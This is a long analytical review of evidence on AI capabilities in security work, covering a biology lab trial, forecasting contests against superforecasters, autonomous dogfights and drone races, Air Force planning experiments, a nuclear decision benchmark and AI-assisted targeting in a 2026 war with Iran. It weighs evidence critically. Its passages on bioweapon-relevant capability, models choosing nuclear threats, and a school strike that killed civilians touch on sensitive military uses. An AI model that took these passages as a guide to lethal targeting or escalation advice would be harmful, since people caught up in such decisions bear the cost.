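The Los Alamos team learned more from watching people work. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers sometimes slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a planner who wants to know how many more people could complete a dangerous task with AI still needs a large trial.

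No public laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's appears to have tested 2026 models, or people who already have laboratory training. The lack of trials with trained people may matter more, because a trained scientist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help experts move into neighbouring fields, but describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The small effect on beginners in Active Site's trial therefore can't be assumed to hold for a chemist or a biologist from another specialty. Despite the limited evidence, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 already treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known biological weapons.

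The delay is due more to the time a trial takes than to its cost. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another set of written biology questions. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. In the METR article, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, proposes that researchers run one about every six months. He adds that trials with teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

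After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had followed bad advice, so the figure may well be too low. If 7% is right, a second trial of 153 beginners would again have too few successes to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

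## Forecasting world events against expert forecasters

Parry and colleagues surveyed their specialists before the laboratory trial's results came out, so nobody could look up the answer. With questions about the future, the answer does not exist yet, so a model cannot have memorised it in training, as Epoch AI points out. Intelligence and planning staff also make such forecasts as part of their jobs. In April 2025, *AI For Strategic Warning*, a report from the US think tank SCSP, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. By late 2026, the best AI systems matched or nearly matched top human forecasters in the two main public comparisons.

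### How forecasts are scored

Forecasters usually give a probability, such as a 70% chance that a ceasefire lasts until the end of the year. The Brier score measures how far these probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all questions

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

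Suppose two analysts assess the same ten ceasefires. The cautious one gives each ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting, and the bold one gives each 95%.

| Ceasefires that last | Cautious analyst | Bold analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.210 | 0.273 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.170 | 0.183 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.130 | 0.093 |

If seven last, the bold analyst does worse than someone who says 50% every time, because each of the three confident mistakes adds 0.90 to the total before averaging. If nine last, being bold improves the analyst's score.

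Exaggerating doesn't help on average. If an event has a true probability of q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p = q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The second term depends only on the question and is largest when both outcomes are equally likely. This makes it hard to compare forecasters who answered different questions, since one set of questions may have been more uncertain.

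An analyst is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A cautious analyst who gives each of ten ceasefires a 70% chance of lasting is perfectly calibrated if seven last, but has not identified which seven. That analyst's Brier score, on which lower is better, would be 0.21. Someone who gave the seven that lasted 90% and the other three 20% would score 0.019.

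Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, convert the Brier score to a scale on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, because a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

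These comparisons have an unusually strong human baseline. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found them barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group who forecast well in tournaments, including one that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and called them superforecasters. They qualify by their forecasting record, whereas most human baselines in other fields consist of people chosen for their occupation or experience.

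### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and the general public. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the rest from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. When the benchmark began, *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters clearly beat the best model on 200 questions. In October 2026, Harford reported Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for the general public and over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

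The claim of parity comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark and whose president is Tetlock. The paper tested whether chance could explain the gap between each leading system and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't show a difference, but they don't establish equality either, for the same reason that the laboratory trial could not rule out a benefit. Still, the systems reached this point sooner than the institute's staff had expected. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

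An earlier claim of parity rested on weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but the questions already had known answers, some of which a web search could have found.

The human score is the weakest part of the current comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous author, counts 39 superforecasters, who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Answers are now available for 521 of their data-series questions and 57 of their market questions. The two types count equally, so half of the human score depends on the 57 market questions. The newest AI systems answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

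Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Each question had about eight superforecasters on average, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, while even the company's most basic jobs typically use 16 or more. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts. AI systems have matched superforecasters who were working in a hurry, which is not the service a government would buy. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

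Scores from different dates also aren't directly comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the scale shifts with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that, on 464 Metaculus questions, leading models beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than experts.

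Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which 173 AI systems (bots) and ten professional forecasters (Pros) shared 99 questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts into one. On Metaculus's scale, zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest result.

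| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is a rough calculation from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. It rules out a lead as large as the Pros had in 2025, but is consistent with a modest lead for either side. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros were ahead "by a large margin" in every tournament, but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

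Teams of bots match teams of Pros, but individual bots do not yet match individual Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, and the bots seem to have gained more from this than the Pros. A government that buys one AI forecaster should therefore give the individual rankings more weight than the team results. A government that combines several should select them carefully, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

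The human baseline may also contain some AI by now. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. He also reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in an open Metaculus contest in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but compares such contests to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests.

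### What the market price contributes

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see a market price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Dominus used scores from August 2026 to calculate how much seeing the price helps entrants.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
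| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models were almost useless without the market price. Seeing it made their forecasts respectable, but they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. This part of the comparison is fair because the superforecasters also saw the prices, but it measures how much each side adds to a crowd's estimate, which is a narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

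Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

An intelligence service often needs answers to questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular general will defect. The 51.5 probably understates, by an unknown amount, what the best systems could do on such questions, because the baseline models also lacked the tools that leading entrants use. Public crowd forecasts on policy questions may also become scarcer, because RAND has closed a programme in which several thousand people forecast geopolitical and policy questions. That programme had supplied some of ForecastBench's questions.

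### War, coups and other rare events

Many of the test questions have little to do with intelligence work. A spring Metaculus question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a ForecastBench question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The questions also tend to resolve soon. All the spring Metaculus questions resolved by May, and although ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, Good Judgment notes that most of its questions scored so far had short horizons. For half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the outcome was already nearly settled.

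There is much less research on forecasting conflict itself. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on 660 cases of possible escalation in 22 countries. Both did worse than a simple statistical formula with eleven inputs, and neither seemed to make much use of recent events. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from countries with little English-language news coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred there. Newer models may well do better, but a service would most want help with the thinly covered countries.

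*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested newer models on 42 checkable questions at 11 points during the early stages of the 2026 Middle East war. The models at first expected rapid containment and later a long war of attrition. Many human analysts probably made the same adjustment, so the study is more useful as a record of how models reason than as a comparison with experts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does compare experts with three AI systems on political events, but it has expert forecasts for only six of those events.

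A single forecast is nearly impossible to judge. For The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), RAND's AI system estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, higher than many experts would estimate. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or its answer. If an expert had said 5%, the system's and expert's Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.04 and 0.0025 if the regime survives, or 0.64 and 0.90 if it falls. Neither outcome would be much evidence of who forecasts better.

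Averages over many questions can also hide a valuable warning. Suppose two of 100 countries have a coup this year. One analyst gives every country a 1% chance and scores 0.0197. Another gives 30% to ten countries, including the two that have coups, and 1% to the rest, and scores 0.0171. Only the second analyst has given the government a list of embassies to prepare, but the scores differ by just 0.0026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* described a gap of 0.017 earlier in 2026 as about a year of AI progress. By that measure, the difference between the two analysts equals less than two months of progress.

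Security planners also need forecasts of AI itself, and both people and AI systems have done badly at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but AI has since solved one.

### How an intelligence service could use AI forecasts

For a yes-or-no question about well-reported events over the next few months, a service can reasonably give a good AI forecast about as much weight as one from a panel of strong human forecasters. The AI forecast is also far cheaper. Alexander says a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while a service could put the same question to an AI system every morning.

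*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a simple way to combine human and AI judgments. A person and an AI system judge a question separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two agree on the right answer 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. The second person's decisions bring overall accuracy to 89.6%. A majority vote of three people would be equally accurate, but this method needs an average of only 1.32 people per question. The gain shrinks if the person and the AI both start from the same market price, since they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

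There is less evidence on what happens when analysts consult a model directly. *LLMs to Fill the Void* cites a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues in which language models improved people's thinking on prediction tasks. Models then forecast much worse than superforecasters. An analyst who overrules a system as good as those of 2026 could easily make the forecast worse, much as the novices in Zhang's biology study seem to have discarded good answers.

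Decisions usually depend on conditional questions, such as how the risk of an attack would change if a government moved troops to a border. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at them. A service that asked an AI system to compare policies would be relying on a skill that the parity results don't cover.

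A probability on its own is also of limited use in a crisis. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI could help by working through many alternatives quickly. Harford adds that forecasting exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together, which they don't do if they only read the machine's answer. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that forecasting should support the structured techniques analysts already use.

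No public test measures how well AI systems forecast from secret sources, so an intelligence service would have to test this itself. It could give its analysts and an AI system the same information, record their forecasts on its own questions before either side sees the other's, and score both once the outcomes are known. The service would have to keep the test secret and run it long enough to score many questions. In the Metaculus tournaments, just under 100 questions were enough to detect the 20-point gap of 2025, but far too few to detect a gap of one or two points.

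## Military piloting and staff planning

AI systems have beaten skilled pilots in dogfights under narrow rules. They also draft military plans much faster than officers do, but the evidence that these plans are as good comes mostly from people's opinions of them. Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, and dogfights can be scored by which pilot gets into a position to shoot the other. A military plan has no such result before a war and often no clear one afterwards, because nobody sees what the rejected plans would have achieved.

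### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew a simulated F-16 fighter. The aircraft could use only guns, so each had to get close and point its nose at the other. The winning software, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot who had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons school.

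The rules gave the software several advantages. It received exact data on the opponent's position and movement, which a real pilot has to work out by eye and from imperfect sensors. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the acceleration that normally helps him judge a turn. The software also scored many of its hits as the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in a simulator endangers no one.

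Five wins out of five gives a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100% for the win rate, by the method used for the Zero Energy results. Even that interval applies only to repeated fights against the same pilot under the same rules. He changed tactics in the fifth fight and lasted longer, so more practice might have helped him.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight software in that time. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights.

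The flights were a much harder engineering test than the simulator, since the software had to fly a real aircraft and follow the safety rules that human pilots train under. They were a much weaker comparison with human pilots, because DARPA did not say who won when it announced the flights in April 2024. In this report's terms, the flights were a demonstration, showing that software could fly a close dogfight safely but not how often it would win.

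Pilots also have to be willing to use such software. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot, convinced that the assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help.

### Drone races against champions

In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* the results of real drone races between their system, Swift, and three human champions. The course had seven gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won.

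| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| All three | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. The races show that it could compete with these three pilots using a camera and computer on the drone. Its overall win rate was 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 79%, so the races don't establish that it would beat them more than half the time.

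Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for a person, and it had motion sensors whose readings the pilots could not feel or see, but the pilots' camera refreshed four times as often as Swift's. The pilots practised on the course for a week, while Swift trained for that course in simulation. Swift was more fragile. A change in lighting could disrupt it, and it was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if their drone still flies.

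In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. It flew with a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres per hour. Another organisation ran the event, which makes the result stronger evidence in one respect. However, the drone raced on a known course against opponents who were not trying to shoot it down.

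### Autonomous air combat since the X-62A

Since the X-62A flights, developers have moved from close dogfights towards longer-range missile combat, which matters more because modern fighter pilots try to fire before they can see the enemy aircraft. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter, with a safety pilot aboard, on three flights of simulated long-range combat, one of them against another crewed Gripen. Late that year, uncrewed jets from Turkey and Australia each shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

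None of these tests produced a published win rate against human pilots. A target drone does not fight back, and the main difficulty of long-range combat is often identifying other aircraft and deciding whether to fire. Planners in 2026 therefore have good evidence that software can fly combat manoeuvres and launch a missile, but they can infer little from the 5–0 simulator score about how an uncrewed fighter would perform in a war.

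People are also likely to keep control of the decision to fire for longer than they keep control of the flying. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper that urges NATO to adopt AI quickly, says the technical, legal and ethical problems of lethal autonomous weapons will take years to resolve. It recommends starting with headquarters staff work, where a person can review the output before anyone acts on it.

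### Courses of action in the DASH experiments

A course of action is a proposed way to carry out a mission, such as which aircraft to send, by what route and with what support. Staff usually draft several so that a commander can compare them. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of two-week experiments, called DASH, to test whether software could help. Companies watched crews at work, wrote tools for them, and tried the tools on simulated problems.

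The second experiment, DASH 2, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In the third experiment, DASH 3, six companies and one military team were asked for complete courses of action, and crews from Canada and the UK took part. The official account is Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

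| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Software's options judged workable | "On par" with people | 97%, for the best tool |
| People's options judged workable | – | 48% |

The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who described the experiment to The War Zone. His account was more cautious than the press release. He said the software produced ten options to the crew's three, but some of the software's options would not have worked. In one example, it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor.

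Thousands of options are useful only if someone can tell which are good. The 6,000 solutions amount to about 300 per problem. The Department of War reported that, in one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain 90 invalid options. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to check the list, far longer than the 16 minutes it took to produce options by hand. A tool that offered only its five best options would save more time.

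The gap in DASH 3 looks too large to be luck. The Air Force's account does not give the number of plans, but even if only 25 plans came from people, 12 of them workable, and 33 from the software, 32 of them workable, the confidence intervals would be 28% to 69% for people and 84% to 99.9% for the software. Plans by the same crew tend to share mistakes, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

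Whether the comparison was fair is a different matter. The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes the crews as a whole. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives further reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment:

- The problems included space, cyber and naval tasks, which most of the crews had not trained for. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
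- The crews normally work with classified networks and real performance data, but had to use unclassified substitutes.
- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered details under deliberate time pressure, while the best software kept all of them.
- The company behind the 97% tool had reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them.

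Some of these conditions would also occur in a war, when officers face unfamiliar problems under stress and would benefit from a tool that can supply every missile's range. But the humans in the comparison were crews working outside their specialties, so the result does not show that software plans better than experienced planners in their own field. The data preparation also matters in practice, because a headquarters in a crisis may not have anyone free to do it.

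DASH 3 also did not fully simulate weather, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The software's best-documented mistake in DASH 2 had been to ignore cloud, and the 97% result is not enough to tell whether the companies had fixed that problem.

"Workable" is also a lower standard than "ready". One of the officers, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were about 80% of a solution and a good place to start. Breaking Defense reported that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step independently had a 97% chance of being right, and nobody checked the work between steps, the whole plan would have about a 67% chance of being right.

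The Air Force began to link the steps of targeting and planning in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which three tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and drew up courses of action. An air battle manager said that his team completed five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time they had needed for one a week earlier. The team had also had a week of practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Ohlund said that decisions were significantly faster, but that the data were still being analyzed.

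*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later DASH round in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew. The Air Force researcher in charge said that a well-designed tool can free an operator's attention, whether the crew is handling aircraft or satellites. That could be a benefit even if the plans are no better, but planners would need to see how the crews used the extra attention.

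The US Army also compared a traditional staff with one that used AI at its Command and General Staff College. The task was mission analysis, in which a staff works out what an order requires, what resources it has and what limits apply. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI made the work more efficient and did well on written products, but still needed human oversight. The experiment also tried AI personas as substitutes for missing specialists. This could be risky, because a staff without a logistics expert, for example, is less able to notice when the persona is wrong about logistics.

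### The claim that planners worked 36% faster

Thunderforge is a project to give AI planning tools to the US military's Indo-Pacific and European commands, and the best-known claim about it also concerns mission analysis. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract, and that the tools combine Scale AI's agents with software from the defence company Anduril and a language model from Microsoft.

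*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary published by Newsroom America, reports that teams using AI finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and that their work was as good or better. It attributes the figures to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". If accurate, the results would be some of the most useful evidence available about military planning, because they compare the speed and quality of staff work with and without AI.

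The claim appears in promotional material for an e-book by Scale AI, the company that builds the tools. The material does not name the organisation behind the test, and no report of the test appears to be public. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how many teams took part, how experienced they were, or whether the tools were assigned at random. It is also unclear whether the graders knew which group had produced which work, and whether the 36% includes time spent checking the AI's output. If there were only three or four teams on each side, one unusually quick team could account for much of the difference.

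A download page for the e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, also broadens the claim by applying the 36% to "strategic and operational planning time" rather than just mission analysis, an early part of planning. If mission analysis took a fifth of planning time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

Scale AI's paper for NATO calls such agents "already proven" in US pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. It also argues that the main near-term benefit will come from more frequent war games and simulations rather than from faster staff work, which is what the 36% measures. These exercises now take specialists days or weeks, but the paper argues that agents could let ordinary planners run them often enough to test a plan during a crisis. That is plausible, but if a simulation is wrong about an enemy,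 running it more often will not correct the error.

A saving of 36% is not surprising and may well be true, but planners should treat it as a supplier's claim until the test report is available. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some early results elsewhere in the US services have fallen short of the hype.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

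The officers who judged the DASH plans could agree on some mistakes, such as using an infrared weapon in thick cloud. Nuclear policy has few such clear answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight AI models respond to nuclear policy questions, and deliberately provided no correct answers. The benchmark (NDM Bench) comes from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank.

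Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Each scenario had versions with different countries as the decision maker. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model answered every version five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, producing about 380,000 responses.

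The models differed most on escalation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of responses, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, did so in 23%. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

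These figures don't show which model is better. A model with a 23% rate may be reckless, or one with an 8% rate may be too timid to deter an attack. The difference between North Korea and the United States may be a bias or may reflect real differences in how the two countries would act. Jensen and colleagues have no human baseline, because experts disagree so much that a fair one would need answers from a wide range of people.

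Even with such a baseline, "expert level" would be hard to define. Suppose ten experts answer a question, and five choose a conventional threat, three choose no escalation and two choose a nuclear threat. Two of these experts picked at random would agree only 31% of the time, while a model that always gave the most popular answer would agree with a random expert 50% of the time. The model would outscore the experts on a test that rewarded agreement, even if the two who chose a nuclear threat were right.

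A baseline of expert answers could show whether a model's answers to a scenario are unusual. If a model often threatens nuclear force in a scenario where no expert in a large and varied group would, an adviser should want to know why. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. They recommend collecting expert answers to their own scenarios next.

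Consistency can be measured without a correct answer. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of escalation prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A headquarters that asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation.

The most consistent model is not necessarily the safest. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses. A model's behaviour in one area was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

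The arms-control result shows a further problem with fixed options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and proposed conditional cooperation every time. A real negotiator would probably do the same. Some apparent refusals to cooperate may therefore have been preferences for an option the test left out.

The tested models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear advice. It recommends that testers repeat every question, vary the country and report each area separately. This method will stay useful for longer than the percentages, and an organisation could apply it to its own planning questions before relying on a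 model's advice.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested AI-supported planning on a far larger scale. US forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it combines intelligence from many sources on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures, and people check the labels. The system then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike a target, and a user can order the strike and watch the result. Language models help staff search and summarise the information. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in this way during the war.

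With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, a pace CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

Military success did not follow at the same rate. O'Connor writes that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that ventured into the Strait of Hormuz. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the military had mostly run out of targets on its list. If the enemy has not given in by that point, finding and striking targets faster is of little use.

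Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done the tasks they were built for. Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state, said that the systems are designed to produce as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether more strikes lead to victory, and in his view leaders confused the two. In the essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, defence analyst Arquilla (2026) places the war in a longer history of strategic bombing that failed to achieve its aims.

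Before Maven existed, the United States had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still did not win. The outcome in Iran is therefore weak evidence that AI made the strategy worse, but much better evidence that a large gain in targeting speed was not enough to make it succeed.

Targeting also went wrong on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Arquilla says the target data predated the school, which opened a decade ago next to a Revolutionary Guard site, and that nobody checked recent satellite images. US officials cited in news reports blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November, so it remains uncertain how much Maven contributed.

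Arquilla argues that the pace left people too little time to check targets. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each received just under three minutes. But that is the average gap between targets, which equals the review time only if one team handled every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel could have spent almost an hour on each. Staff had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The right question for a commander is still the one behind his calculation, how long a person actually spent on each decision.

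The system's defenders reply that it gives people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people still validate what the models find. It also cites army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

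That last comparison is between an exercise and a war, and between modern software and the technology of two decades earlier. Better communications and sensors may explain part of the hundredfold difference. The comparison also measures only how much a cell could do, and a cell can process a target quickly even when the information behind it is wrong.

Cukor's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A staff that gathers data faster can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Commanders make that choice, and the figures from Iran suggest that they used much of the saved time to strike more targets. If one target in a hundred is a mistake, a force that strikes 100 a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. Checking would have to become ten times as reliable to keep the number of mistakes constant.

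Other defenders point to benefits beyond the number of targets. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command. Epic Fury is the US name for the operation. Conley may not have meant Maven, and it is hard to know how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost. NATO has continued with its own version of Maven, which it declared fully operational in August, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In that article, M.L.R. Smith defines strategy as working out how means relate to political ends. He argues that judgement matters more as analysis becomes easier to produce, though he leaves open whether AI might one day exercise judgement.

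The two sides mostly disagree about what to measure. Defenders have published figures mainly on how well the system performs its task, such as targets struck per day and staff per target. Critics judge the targeting by whether strikes hit what commanders intended and whom else they killed, and the strategy by whether Iran changed its policy. On the critics' measures, the war provides no comparison with a campaign fought without Maven.

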